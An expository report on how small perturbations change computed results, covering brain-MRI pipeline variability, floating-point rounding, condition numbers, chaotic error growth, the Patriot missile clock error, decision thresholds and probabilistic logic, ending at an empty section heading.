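# Noise sensitivity of formal and computational reasoning

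## What it means for a computed result to be repeatable, stable and correct

A computation is sensitive to noise when a change that is irrelevant to the question changes the answer. For example, FreeSurfer is a popular program that measures the volumes of brain structures from MRI scans. In *The Effects of FreeSurfer Version, Workstation Type, and Macintosh Operating System Version*, Gronenschild, Habets and colleagues (2012) ran it on the same thirty scans under two releases of the Macintosh operating system, and the volumes differed by 3 to 4 per cent on average. Running it twice under the same release gave exactly the same volumes.

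This problem is old in numerical analysis, the branch of mathematics that studies how errors spread through calculations. Similar problems arise in logic, where a derivation may start from premises that are only probably true, and in machine learning, where an invisible change to a photograph can change the label a program gives it. Each field has its own word for the disturbance, so this report uses "perturbation" for any change to the input, the arithmetic or the wording that should not matter to the question asked. A "pipeline" is a fixed sequence of programs, such as FreeSurfer, that turns raw data into a result.

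### Four properties

The FreeSurfer volumes can be wrong even though they have many digits and come out the same every time, two qualities that invite trust.

The international vocabulary of metrology (JCGM, 2012) defines precision as the closeness of agreement between repeated measurements. A single number cannot show this, even if it has many digits and would be called precise in everyday speech. According to the same vocabulary, a measurement result should include its uncertainty unless the uncertainty is negligible for the purpose. A crisp result is one given without any uncertainty, such as a label, a yes or no, or a volume of 4.2837 cubic centimetres. Computers print crisp results by default, whether or not the uncertainty is negligible.

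A program is repeatable if it gives the same output when run again on the same input and machine. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) uses a similar definition in *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), which requires that a researcher can reliably repeat her own computation. The related terms "reproducible" and "replicable" are less useful because ACM has swapped their meanings. A program is stable if its output changes little when its input or arithmetic changes slightly. A result is correct if it is the right answer or, for a quantity, close to the true value. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) calls this closeness accuracy.

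Some deliberately silly programs show that a result can be repeatable, stable or correct without being all three. Suppose each program must report the volume of a patient's hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, and the true volume is 4 cubic centimetres to the nearest whole number.

| Program | Precise | Repeatable | Stable | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prints a fresh random number with twelve decimals | yes | no | no | no |
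| Scrambles the bits of the scan file into one digit | no | yes | no | only by luck |
| Prints 6.9, 7.0 or 7.1 at random | no | no | yes | no |
| Tosses a coin between 4 and 9, and gets 4 | no | no | no | yes, this once |
| Always prints 7 | no | yes | yes | no |

The last program, which prints 7, would pass any test of repeatability or stability. JCGM divides measurement error into a random part, which varies unpredictably between repeats, and a systematic part, which stays constant or varies predictably. The program has no random error, so averaging a thousand runs would not make its answer more accurate.

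Repeatability is also easy to arrange. If a laboratory fixes every random number, freezes the operating system and forbids updates, its pipeline will give the same output for the same scan. Glatard, Lewis and colleagues (2015), in *Reproducibility of neuroimaging analyses across operating systems*, describe the single frozen platform as the usual remedy and call virtual machines and software containers, which package a program with its surroundings, "only workarounds". Freezing the platform keeps the instability from showing but does not remove it.

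Correctness is harder to test than the other properties because a test needs the true value, and a living patient's hippocampus cannot be removed to measure it. Testing stability takes only a second run. If two runs that ought to agree differ by 3 per cent, at most one of them is right to four digits, and possibly neither is. Gronenschild and colleagues say that their differences do not show which version of the software is more accurate, and that they would have needed measurements by hand or from tissue to find out. Agreement between two runs is not by itself evidence of correctness, since the program that prints 7 also gives the same result every time.

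A correct program can be unstable because of the problem it solves. If the program tests whether a volume is below 4.000, the right answer is yes for 3.999 and no for 4.001. The question itself magnifies the small difference between the inputs. Numerical analysts distinguish this effect from faults in the program by assigning the problem a condition number, the largest factor by which it can magnify a small relative error in its input.

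### Where the noise comes in

Noise can enter before any program runs. An MRI scanner picks up electrical noise, the patient breathes and shifts, and another scanner records the same head a little differently. *Benchmarking the Reproducibility of Brain MRI Segmentation Across Scanners and Time* (2025) used FastSurfer, a neural-network counterpart of FreeSurfer, to measure brain volumes in fifteen sessions from a dataset of volunteers who travel between scanners. The volumes were highly consistent over five consecutive days on one scanner. Across other scanners and sites, the left hippocampus ranged from 4.16 to 4.53 cubic centimetres, and the right amygdala, a smaller structure, from 1.50 to 1.85. The paper puts this noise at up to 10 per cent, which seems too low for the amygdala, since its largest volume is 23 per cent above its smallest.

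A computer rounds at nearly every step of its arithmetic, and the exact rounding depends on the processor, the compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) and the operating system's libraries of mathematical functions. Changing the operating system can therefore change the computed size of a hippocampus.

A learned model has a source of noise that an ordinary program lacks. Training usually starts from random numbers and runs through the examples in random order, and a single starting number, called the seed, determines both. Training twice on the same data with different seeds produces two somewhat different models, though each may be perfectly repeatable once trained. *Uncertain but Useful* (2025) turns this variability in an image-processing network into extra training data. Seeds also matter outside training, since many ordinary pipelines draw random numbers.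 In *A numerical variability approach to results stability tests* (2023), changing the seed of a neuroimaging application changed its results about as much as randomising its rounding did.

When the input is a question in ordinary language, its wording is another source of variation. "Is 3,599 a prime number?" and "Tell me whether 3,599 is prime" have the same correct answer, so if a system answers them differently, at least one of its answers is wrong.

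Changing the method of analysis is different from changing the operating system. An analyst may pick another program, another atlas (the map that divides the brain into named regions) or another set of background variables to adjust for, and the result may well change. But she can report and defend that choice, and two defensible methods may measure slightly different things. There is no anatomical reason to prefer one release of an operating system over another. Version 5.0.0 of FreeSurfer changed how the program corrects uneven image brightness and removes the skull from the image. Gronenschild and colleagues found that the volumes it produced differed from those of earlier versions by 8.8 per cent on average, roughly twice the effect of the operating system. They expected these changes of method to be the main cause.

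The choice of method can change a study's conclusions even when the measurements look alike. Can, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *A Scientific Claim Stability Framework for Evaluating MRI Morphometry Pipelines*, compared FreeSurfer with FastSurfer on identical scans. The two programs ranked brain regions in much the same order by strength of evidence, yet the short lists of regions that supported each scientific claim barely overlapped, and all eight comparisons were classed as fragile. The size of the disagreement also depended on which variables the analysis adjusted for. Can and colleagues call these changes perturbations too, using the word more broadly. Separating chosen changes from unchosen ones matters for deciding who is responsible. Their result gives a researcher reason to justify her method, but when a result changes with the operating system, she has no choice of method to justify.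 The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because a new version of FreeSurfer that arrives unnoticed in a routine update is a change of method that nobody chose.

### Floating-point numbers and the order of addition

Computers store most fractional and very large numbers as floating-point numbers, which consist of a sign, a fixed number of binary digits, and an exponent that sets the position of the binary point. Single precision keeps 24 significant bits, or about seven decimal digits, and double precision keeps 53, or about sixteen. Goldberg points out in *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic* that almost every programming language has floating-point numbers.

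Storing numbers with a fixed count of digits forces rounding. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an AI company's account of why language models give varying answers, illustrates this with three decimal digits. The exact sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, which needs five digits, so the machine rounds it to 1,250. Single precision reaches this limit at 16,777,216 (2 to the 24th power), where adding 1 leaves the number unchanged.

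Because each addition rounds, the order of the additions matters. In school arithmetic (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c). In double precision, with 1e20 standing for a 1 followed by twenty zeros:

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Double-precision numbers near 1e20 are 16,384 apart. In the first line, the machine adds 0.1 to 1e20 and rounds the sum back to 1e20, losing the 0.1 before the subtraction. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains.

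Thinking Machines also added eight numbers (1, 0.01, 0.00001, 0.0000000001 and their negatives) in 10,000 random orders. The exact sum is zero, but the computer returned 102 different sums, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero. Errors of that size do harm only if a later step magnifies them or compares them with a threshold.

A deterministic program, one that leaves nothing to chance, can give the same result every time on one machine and a different result on another, because its source code specifies a formula but leaves many of the roundings open. A machine with four processor cores may add up a million numbers in four batches, while a machine with sixteen cores may use sixteen, so the partial sums round differently. Implementations of mathematical functions also vary. Glatard and colleagues found that two versions of the standard Linux library, from 2006 and 2013, gave values for the sine of 0.042260922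 that differed in the last bit, a gap of about four billionths.

*The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* describes platforms on which adding a "print" statement to look for a bug changes the numerical result. This could happen under the common scheme on older 32-bit Intel machines, because their processors held intermediate values with more digits than main memory did. An extra instruction could move a value to memory and round it again. *Numerical Replication of Computer Simulations* names compiler options and the run-time environment as other causes of differing results, and concludes that guaranteeing identical results from two runs may be impossible in practice.

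Parallel hardware can remove repeatability. If many cores add their contributions to one total in whatever order they finish, the order varies from run to run, and so does the rounding. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) notes that deep learning is sometimes extremely sensitive to such effects. This variation is not inevitable, since Thinking Machines multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got identical results each time. The result did change with the size of the batch. Multiplying one row alone, and then multiplying the same row as part of a block of 2,048, gave entries that differed by as much as 1,669, in sums whose terms ran to about a million and largely cancelled. On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many other people are using it, so a user may see answers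 vary even though the program is deterministic.

### Random and worst-case perturbations

How stable a program looks depends on how the perturbation is chosen. A random perturbation, such as sensor noise, arises by chance. A worst-case perturbation is the one of a given size that changes the output most, and finding it usually takes a search.

When the pixels of a million-pixel photograph are changed at random, some changes raise a program's score and others lower it, so most of their effects cancel. Someone who knows the program can choose changes that all move the score in the same direction, which has a far larger total effect even though no single change is larger. A program may therefore survive every random perturbation in a test and still fail on one that the tester would never have tried.

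The right test depends on the threat. Random trials give a fair idea of how often electrical noise in a hospital scanner will cause problems, because nobody controls the noise to harm the patient. They are less informative for a filter that must stop forged documents, because forgers search for forgeries it will miss. Rounding doesn't fit either case exactly. It follows fixed rules, so it is not random, but nobody directs it to cause errors. Numerical analysts often imitate it with random errors. Monte Carlo arithmetic, for example, runs a program many times with random rounding errors to see which digits of the result stay the same.

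### What counts as small

Any program changes its answer if the input changes enough, so calling a program unstable requires a limit on the size of the change. A sensible limit is the variation seen in ordinary use. For a scan, that is the difference between two scans of the same person on the same machine, or on different machines if the study uses several. For arithmetic, it is a change in the last bit or so, which a routine library update can cause. For a question, it is the range of ways people ask it.

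The size of a perturbation and the size of its effect need to be measured separately. Gronenschild and colleagues cite an earlier study in which rescanning people on the same scanner changed the measured volumes of nine deep brain structures by 3.2 per cent on average. Changing the operating system changed the volumes of the same structures by about 2 per cent. It is somewhat reassuring that the software added less variation than a second scan would have, but 2 per cent is still a remarkable change when the scan itself is the same.

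Average variability can hide failures in individual cases. *Numerical Uncertainty in Linear Registration* (2025) applied Monte Carlo arithmetic to three programs that align a brain scan with a standard template. SPM was much more stable than FSL and ANTs, which had similar typical variability. But with ANTs, four people's alignments that had passed a visual check under normal rounding failed it once the rounding varied.

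## How a small change becomes a large one in a computation

Rounding changes a double-precision number by at most about one part in 10¹⁶. If an error of that size spoils the alignment of a brain scan, something must have magnified it. Four things commonly do: the problem itself may be sensitive, the algorithm may be a poor way to solve it, the program may repeat a step that enlarges errors, or the program may compare a number with a threshold. The cause matters because a remedy for one can be useless against another. For instance, computing with more digits can fix the errors caused by a bad formula but not those caused by a bad measurement.

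### Ill-conditioned problems

Take two equations in two unknowns:

x + y = 2

x + 1.0001y = 2.0001

Consider the equations x + y = 2 and x + 1.0001y = 2.0001. Subtracting the first from the second gives 0.0001y = 0.0001, so y = 1 and x = 1. If 2.0001 is changed to 2.0002, the same subtraction gives 0.0001y = 0.0002, so y = 2 and x = 0. A change of 0.005 per cent in one number has doubled one unknown and reduced the other to zero. The arithmetic is exact, so rounding did not cause this. On a graph, the equations are two almost parallel lines that cross at the solution, so a tiny shift in one line moves the crossing point a long way.

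The condition number measures this sensitivity. Higham (2020), in *What Is a Condition Number?*, defines it for a function f at an input x. Consider all changes to x up to some small relative size, find the one that changes f(x) most in relative terms, and divide the relative change in the output by the size allowed for the input. The condition number is the limit of this ratio as the allowed size shrinks to zero. For small changes it gives an error bound:

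relative change in output ≲ condition number × relative change in input

When the input is a single number, the condition number is |x f′(x) / f(x)|. For the natural logarithm this is 1/|ln x|, which is about 1,000 at x = 1.001. Raising x by 0.1 per cent, from 1.001 to 1.002, therefore roughly doubles its logarithm.

For a system of linear equations Ax = b, where A holds the coefficients and b the right-hand sides, the condition number is κ(A) = ‖A‖ ‖A⁻¹‖. The double bars stand for a measure of size. One common choice is the largest entry of a vector, ignoring signs, and the largest row sum of a matrix, again ignoring signs. A set of lecture notes, the University of Illinois' *Condition Numbers*, derives the bound in a few lines. If b changes by Δb, the solution changes by Δx = A⁻¹Δb, so ‖Δx‖ is at most ‖A⁻¹‖ ‖Δb‖. Since b = Ax, ‖b‖ is at most ‖A‖ ‖x‖. Combining the two gives

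‖Δx‖ / ‖x‖ ≤ ‖A‖ ‖A⁻¹‖ × ‖Δb‖ / ‖b‖

In the example, the larger absolute row sum of A is 2.0001. The inverse has rows (10,001, −10,000) and (−10,000, 10,000), so its larger absolute row sum is 20,001. The condition number is the product of these two sums, about 40,004.

A relative change of 0.005 per cent in b changed the solution by 100 per cent, while the bound allows a change of 200 per cent. According to MathWorks' *What is the Condition Number of a Matrix?* (2017), this kind of estimate is rarely tight, yet nobody can find a better one. Both can be true because the condition number describes the worst case, and most perturbations change the solution less. In this example, raising the first right-hand side to 2.0001 and lowering the second to 2.0000 gives x = 3.0001, y = −1, which is the full 200 per cent change, although the changes to b are no larger than before.

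The Illinois notes also give a rule of thumb for lost digits. If the entries of A and b are accurate to s decimal digits and the condition number is about 10ʷ, the solution is accurate to about s − w digits. Here w is 4.6, so if the right-hand sides are measured to five digits, we should expect less than one accurate digit in x and y. A more precise computer will not help. *On the Condition of Numerical Problems* makes this explicit by defining the condition number for an algorithm that runs with infinite precision, so every error in the output comes from the input.

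Checking the answer by substitution doesn't catch the problem either. Substituting x = 0 and y = 2 into the original equations gives left-hand sides of 2 and 2.0002, against the required 2 and 2.0001. The match is close even though both unknowns are far from their correct values. Numerical analysts call the mismatch the residual, and a small residual implies a small error only when the problem is well conditioned.

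The effect of a small change also depends on what one wants to know, because the same data can strongly support one conclusion and barely support another. In both versions of the problem, x + y is exactly 2, so the change does not matter to anyone who needs only the sum.

### Unstable algorithms

A computation can also go badly wrong when small changes in the input have only a small effect on the exact answer. The equation x² − 10⁸x + 1 = 0 has one root very close to 10⁸ and another very close to 10⁻⁸. The smaller root is almost exactly the constant term divided by 10⁸, so changing either coefficient by 1 per cent changes the root by about 1 per cent. A large error in the computed root would therefore come from the method used to compute it.

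The formula taught in schools gives the smaller root as

(10⁸ − √(10¹⁶ − 4)) / 2

Double precision can hold 10¹⁶ − 4 exactly. Its square root is about 10⁸ − 0.00000002, but double-precision numbers of that size are about 0.0000000149 apart, so the computer rounds it to 10⁸ − 0.0000000149. The relative error is only about 5 parts in 10¹⁷. Subtracting the rounded value from 10⁸ cancels the leading digits, which are nearly all the same, and leaves 0.0000000149 instead of 0.00000002. Halving this gives a root of 7.45 × 10⁻⁹, about 25 per cent too small.

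This is cancellation. The subtraction itself is exact here. The error comes from the square root, where it was negligible beside 10⁸, but after the subtraction it is a quarter of the answer. UT Austin's course text *Catastrophic cancellation* gives a version that can be worked by hand, using x² + 25x + γ = 0 with every intermediate result cut to three digits. If γ is 1, the discriminant is 625 − 4 = 621, its square root is 24.9 to three digits, and the computed root is (−25 + 24.9)/2 = −0.05. The true root is −0.0401, so the percentage error is about the same as it was for the harder equation in double precision.

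A program can avoid this error without better data or more precision. *Loss of Significance* explains that the two roots of ax² + bx + c = 0 multiply to c/a, so the program can compute the larger root, which involves no subtraction of nearly equal numbers, and divide c/a by it to get the smaller one. For the equation above, the larger root comes out as 10⁸ and the smaller one as 1/10⁸ = 10⁻⁸, correct to about sixteen digits. Using more digits would also have worked for this equation, but the school formula would fail again with a large enough middle coefficient.

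Numerical analysts explain what is wrong with the school formula by distinguishing two errors. The forward error is the distance between the computed answer and the true one. Higham's *What Is Backward Error?* (2020) defines the backward error as "how much the data must be perturbed to produce the approximate solution". An algorithm is backward stable if its backward error is always on the order of a rounding error, so that its answer is exactly right for a problem very slightly different from the one it received. James Wilkinson developed this style of analysis in the 1950s and 1960s, with his biggest successes in linear algebra.

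The school formula's root, 7.45 × 10⁻⁹, is exact for the equation x² − 10⁸x + 0.745 = 0, whose constant term is 25 per cent smaller than the original. Even if the change is shared between the two coefficients, each must move by almost 15 per cent. These changes are far too large to come from rounding the input, so the formula is not backward stable.

The two ideas fit together in a rule of thumb:

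forward error ≲ condition number × backward error

The condition number is a property of the problem, while the backward error depends on the algorithm. For the nearly parallel lines, the standard method is Gaussian elimination with partial pivoting, which removes the unknowns one at a time and reorders the equations to avoid dividing by small numbers. According to the Illinois notes, it typically leaves a small residual however badly conditioned the system is. In double precision its backward error would be around 10⁻¹⁶, so the expected error in x and y is about 40,000 times that, or 4 parts in 10¹². If the right-hand sides came from an instrument with an error of 0.005 per cent, the instrument would account for almost all the uncertainty in x and y. Higham's *What is Numerical Stability?* (2020) concludes that once the backward error is no larger than the uncertainty in the data, the algorithm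 has done as well as anyone can expect.

A condition number depends on how one measures a small change, so the error cannot be divided quite so cleanly between the problem and the algorithm. Higham's formula for the condition number of a polynomial's root gives about 10⁸ for the smaller root above, which would make the problem extremely ill-conditioned. This is because the formula compares a change in any coefficient with the largest coefficient, so changing the constant term from 1 to 0.99 counts as a change of one part in 10¹⁰. The problem is well-conditioned only if the error in each coefficient is small compared with that coefficient. Errors from storing the coefficients in a computer are of this kind, but measurement errors may not be.

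### Errors that grow with every step

Many programs apply the same step over and over. If each step enlarges errors a little, the result after many steps can be worthless.

The standard simple example of error growth is the rule x → 4x(1 − x), applied repeatedly to a number between 0 and 1. One step multiplies a small error in x by about |4 − 8x|, which is close to 4 when x is near 0 and close to 0 when x is near ½. On average, the error doubles at each step. Writing x as sin²(πM/2), where M also lies between 0 and 1, shows why. The rule then becomes a simpler one, which doubles M if it is at most ½ and otherwise replaces it with 2 − 2M. Both cases exactly double a small error in M. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, used this simpler rule as an idealisation of a model of convection, and noted that a sufficiently small error ε becomes 2ᵏε after k steps.

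The tent map M sends x to 2x if x is at most 0.5, and to 2(1 − x) otherwise. Starting from 0.2, M gives 0.4, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 and so on forever. Starting from 0.201, it gives 0.402, 0.804, 0.392, 0.784, 0.432, 0.864, 0.272, 0.544, 0.912. The gap between the two sequences doubles at each step, from 0.001 at the start to 0.512 at the ninth step, which is more than half the range from 0 to 1. A rounding error of 2⁻⁵³ takes longer to grow, but it reaches an eighth of the range after 50 doublings and the full range after 53.

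A computer that runs the simple rule from 0.2 in double precision follows the correct pattern of 0.4, 0.8 for dozens of steps, then drifts away, and at step 55 it reaches 0 and stays there. Every run gives this same wrong result. None of the 55 steps involves rounding, since doubling a binary number and subtracting it from 2 are both exact here. The only error is in the starting value, because binary digits cannot represent 0.2 exactly and the stored number is too large by about 10⁻¹⁷.

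Each step uses up about one binary digit of the starting value, so storing twice as many digits gives about twice as many accurate steps, and a thousand steps would need roughly a thousand digits. The extra digits must also be correct. If the starting value is a measurement, only a better measurement can extend the forecast, and one that is a thousand times more accurate adds only about ten steps.

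Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had seen this behaviour in a crude weather model with twelve variables, as he recounts in *The Essence of Chaos* (2005). He stopped the computer to examine part of a run more closely, typed in a line of numbers from an earlier printout and restarted it. An hour later, the machine had simulated about two months of weather, and the new numbers looked nothing like the old ones. He suspected a faulty vacuum tube. But when he compared the printouts, the two runs agreed at first, then differed by one unit in the last decimal place, then by several. The differences doubled about every four simulated days until all resemblance disappeared during the second month.

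The computer was working properly. Lorenz had programmed it to print the variables to three decimal places so that they would fit on one line, and he had typed in the rounded values. The machine held six decimal places internally, according to *Edward Norton Lorenz* (Emanuel, 2011), a memoir by a fellow meteorologist. The timing makes sense, because an error of 0.0005 that doubles every four days passes 1 after eleven doublings, or 44 days. In a popular retelling by the American Physical Society (APS), he typed .506 instead of .506127, but his own account does not include those figures. The date is also uncertain, since Emanuel puts the episode in 1961 but Lorenz recalls describing it at a meeting in Tokyo in 1960.

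In the 1963 paper, Lorenz left out the printout and showed mathematically that in a broad class of deterministic systems, a solution that never settles into repetition must be unstable, so two states that differ by "imperceptible amounts" can evolve into considerably different ones. Since nobody can observe the atmosphere without error, he concluded that precise forecasts of the very distant future are impossible if the atmosphere behaves this way. He did not claim that it does, and he could not tell from his results whether "very distant" meant days or centuries. To find out for a given model, he proposed running it twice from nearly identical starting conditions and seeing how long the runs stayed close. Gronenschild and colleagues in effect carried out the same test when they changed the operating system under FreeSurfer.

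Emanuel points out that in a simple chaotic system, a small enough starting error allows an accurate forecast as far ahead as one likes. But in systems that mix large and small scales, such as one that Lorenz studied in 1969, errors in the smallest features grow fastest and spread to larger ones, and the forecast has a fixed horizon however small the starting error is. Forecasters deal with this by running a model many times from slightly different, equally plausible starting states, as Lorenz suggested. The more the runs differ, the less they can be trusted, and their average is likely to be a better forecast than any single run. Monte Carlo arithmetic applies much the same idea to rounding.

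Repeating a step does not by itself make a small error grow. Whether the steps widen or narrow the gap between nearby values matters much more than how many steps there are. For example, a common method for finding the square root of 2 replaces a guess x with the average of x and 2/x. Guesses of 1.4 and 1.5 become 1.41429 and 1.41667 after one step, and after two steps they agree to five decimal places. Each step shrinks the error, so the program recovers from a bad first guess or a rounding error along the way.

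### A clock that ran slow

Errors can also accumulate without being amplified. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The US General Accounting Office's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the way the computer handled time.

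The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, which is exact. To predict where a missile would appear next, the computer had to convert the count into seconds using 24-bit registers. One tenth has no finite binary expansion, just as one third has no finite decimal one. Skeel inferred in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that the computer used a value for one tenth cut off after 23 binary places, which is 838,860/8,388,608. This value is too small by one part in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, so every converted time was too short by that proportion. The error was 0.0034 seconds after one hour, 0.0275 after eight hours, and 0.3433 after the 100 hours for which the Dhahran battery had been running.

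The error grew in proportion to the time since the system was last switched on, not exponentially, as small errors do in a chaotic system. If it had doubled every hour from the same start, it would have passed a third of a second by the eighth hour.

A timing error of a third of a second matters because a Scud travels so fast. After detecting a missile, the radar looked for it next in a calculated region of the sky called the range gate. GAO reported that the gate was off by 55 metres after eight hours and 687 metres after 100. (This implies a speed of about 2,000 metres per second, somewhat faster than the 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,680 metres per second, that GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud.) Project officials told GAO that the system would lose a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 per cent. Data from Israel had shown a 20 per cent shift after eight hours, and at that rate the system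 would fail after about 20 hours.

Skeel noticed that this error alone should have been harmless. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both readings are too short by one part in a million, so is the difference between them. It did harm because an incomplete repair had made the result worse. Programmers had written a more accurate conversion routine to cope with fast missiles, but they had inserted it in only some of the half-dozen places that needed it. The program was therefore subtracting an inaccurate time from an accurate one, so the two errors no longer cancelled.

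The Army could have reset the clock to zero by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds. On 21 February the project office warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. A correct clock might not have saved the barracks, since Skeel also reports serious doubts about whether the Patriot could hit Scuds at all.

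### Thresholds

The Patriot's timing error grew smoothly, but the battery's ability to track a Scud ended abruptly after about 20 hours. Any program that turns a number into a decision has a threshold like this, where a small change in the number changes the decision.

Suppose a program answers yes when a score is above a threshold and no otherwise. The margin m is the distance between the true score and the threshold. If the measured score includes Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the answer flips when the noise pushes the score across the threshold. The probability of a flip is Φ(−m/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. This probability is 50 per cent when the margin is 0, 31 per cent at 0.5σ, 16 per cent at σ, 2.3 per cent at 2σ and 0.13 per cent at 3σ.

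Suppose the threshold for hippocampal volume is 4 cubic centimetres and the noise is 0.1. A patient whose true volume is 4.05 gets the wrong answer 31 per cent of the time, and two independent scans disagree 43 per cent of the time. For a patient at 4.2, the figures are 2.3 and 4.4 per cent. The program and the noise are the same for both patients, so a single error rate for the program would not describe either of them.

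Averaging sixteen measurements with independent errors cuts σ to a quarter, which turns a margin of 0.5σ into one of 2σ and lowers the first patient's risk from 31 to 2.3 per cent. Rerunning a repeatable program on the same scan does not reduce σ, because every run has the same error.

No improvement to a yes/no function can remove the jump between its answers if it gives both answers and any input can be changed gradually into any other without leaving the set of allowed inputs. Images whose pixels may take any brightness meet this second condition. A path of allowed inputs then joins any input that gets a yes to any input that gets a no. The midpoint gets one answer or the other, so one half of the path still has a yes at one end and a no at the other. That half can be divided in the same way, and after 50 halvings the two ends are about 10⁻¹⁵ of the original path apart and still get opposite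 answers.

A designer can choose where the jump falls. If real inputs form two well-separated groups, the boundary can go in the gap between them, where it does no harm. Brain volumes have no such gap because they vary continuously from person to person.

A measurement or a reconstructed image escapes the argument because its output can change gradually. The Lipschitz constant expresses how gradually. It is the smallest number L for which

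‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and y. The average brightness of an image has a Lipschitz constant of 1 if one measures the change in an image by its most altered pixel, because the average cannot change by more than that. A yes/no function coded as 1 and 0 has no finite Lipschitz constant on a connected set, since its output changes by 1 between inputs that are as close together as one likes. Having a finite constant is no guarantee of good behaviour, however. For the two nearly parallel lines, L is 20,001, the size of A⁻¹. Unlike the condition number, the Lipschitz constant compares absolute changes and covers all inputs at once.

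The Lipschitz constant is useful for decisions that compare a continuous score with a threshold. If the score has Lipschitz constant L and lies a distance m from the threshold, no perturbation smaller than m/L, random or deliberate, can flip the answer. At the threshold m is zero, so the guarantee covers no perturbation. The Netlib guide to LAPACK, a linear-algebra library, calls a problem ill-posed if its condition number is infinite or does not exist, and a yes/no question at its threshold fits that description.

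Near a threshold, it is often more honest to decline to answer. With an abstention band of 2σ, the program returns yes only if the measured score is more than 2σ above the threshold, no only if it is more than 2σ below, and "undecided" in between. The probability of a wrong yes or no is then at most 2.3 per cent, wherever the true score lies. The output can still jump from yes to undecided or from undecided to no, but a small perturbation can no longer turn a yes straight into a no. The drawback is that the program is often undecided near the threshold. For example, a patient whose true volume is 2σ above the threshold will get no verdict half the time.

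### Matching the remedy to the mechanism

Two experiments can largely distinguish these cases. Running the program with more digits on the same input shows whether rounding matters, and changing the input by about as much as its uncertainty shows whether the data are good enough for the question. If the answer changes only in the first experiment, the algorithm is probably at fault, but better programming won't help if it changes only in the second. Real pipelines often combine several mechanisms, as the Patriot did when it subtracted two large clock readings, let the error build up for 100 hours and then compared the result with the edge of a range gate.

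| Mechanism | Symptom | More digits | Better algorithm | Better data | Abstention band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill-conditioned problem | Answer moves a lot when the input barely changes, even in exact arithmetic | Only if rounding exceeds the error in the data | No | Yes | Avoids false confidence, but does not improve the answer |
| Unstable algorithm | Formulas that are equal in algebra give different numbers | Usually | Yes | No | No |
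| Chaotic repetition | Two runs agree at first, then separate at a steady doubling rate | Delays the separation if the starting value is exact | No | Delays the separation | Useful once repeated runs disagree |
| Steady accumulation | Error grows in proportion to running time | Yes | Yes, or a regular reset | No | No |
| Threshold | Answers flip for cases close to the cut-off | Only if rounding is the main noise | Only if it reduces the noise in the score | Fewer flips | Yes, at the price of undecided cases |

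## Logical derivation from uncertain premises

A logical derivation involves no rounding. An argument is valid if its conclusion cannot be false when its premises are all true, so valid steps from true premises lead to a true conclusion, however many steps there are. But people are rarely certain of their premises. In *The Logic of Uncertainty*, Edgington (1995) describes a student, John, who reads on a notice board that either Dullard or Bright will give this week's logic lecture. He then meets Bright hurrying away to an appointment, infers that Dullard will be lecturing, and goes to the pub. The notice might be wrong, or Bright might remember in time that he promised to lecture. How sure should John be of his conclusion?

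### The uncertainty sum

The philosopher Ernest Adams answered this question in the 1960s. Call the probability that a statement is false its uncertainty, u. If premises A₁ to Aₙ entail a conclusion C, then

u(C) ≤ u(A₁) + u(A₂) + … + u(Aₙ)

If John is 99 per cent sure of each of his two premises, he should be at least 98 per cent sure that Dullard is lecturing.

The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false. The probability that at least one premise is false is at most the sum of each premise's probability of being false, because the sum counts cases where several premises are false more than once. Edgington illustrates this with a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8, which stand for the probabilities of two premises. The matches fit lengthwise only if they overlap by at least 0.7, so both premises are true with probability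 at least 0.7. The probability that at least one premise is false is therefore at most 0.3, the sum of 0.1 and 0.2.

Probable premises can guarantee a minimum probability for a conclusion only if the argument is valid. If Mary has a 90 per cent chance of a higher test mark than John, and John has an 80 per cent chance of a higher mark than Sue, then Mary has at least a 70 per cent chance of a higher mark than Sue. In a tennis tournament, the same two figures would place no limit on Mary's chance of beating Sue, because Sue can beat Mary even if Mary beats John and John beats Sue.

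A conclusion logically derived from ten premises, each with probability 0.99, has probability at least 0.90. With a hundred such premises, the uncertainties add up to 1, so the lower bound falls to 0. A lottery with a hundred tickets and exactly one winner shows that the conclusion's probability can be this low. "Ticket 1 will lose" has probability 0.99, and so does the same statement about every other ticket. Together, the hundred statements entail that every ticket will lose, which is certainly false.

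If the hundred premises are independent, they are all true with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If they are either all true or all false, that probability is 0.99. The individual probabilities therefore only limit the probability of the whole set to between 0 and 0.99, and its exact value depends on how the premises are related.

David Makinson's preface paradox has the same structure as the lottery paradox. An author believes every statement in her book but admits in the preface that the book must contain a mistake. She seems to contradict herself, because her statements together entail that there is no mistake. But if the book makes 300 independent statements, each with probability 0.99, the probability that they are all true is about 0.05, so she is right to be confident of both the preface and each statement.

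She does have to give up the principle that anyone who may believe p and may believe q may also believe "p and q". Edgington argues that using this principle once does little harm but using it many times lets uncertainty build up, and that only an account of belief in degrees can explain the difference. Someone could keep the principle by reserving the word "belief" for complete certainty, but then people would believe almost nothing.

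### Redundant premises

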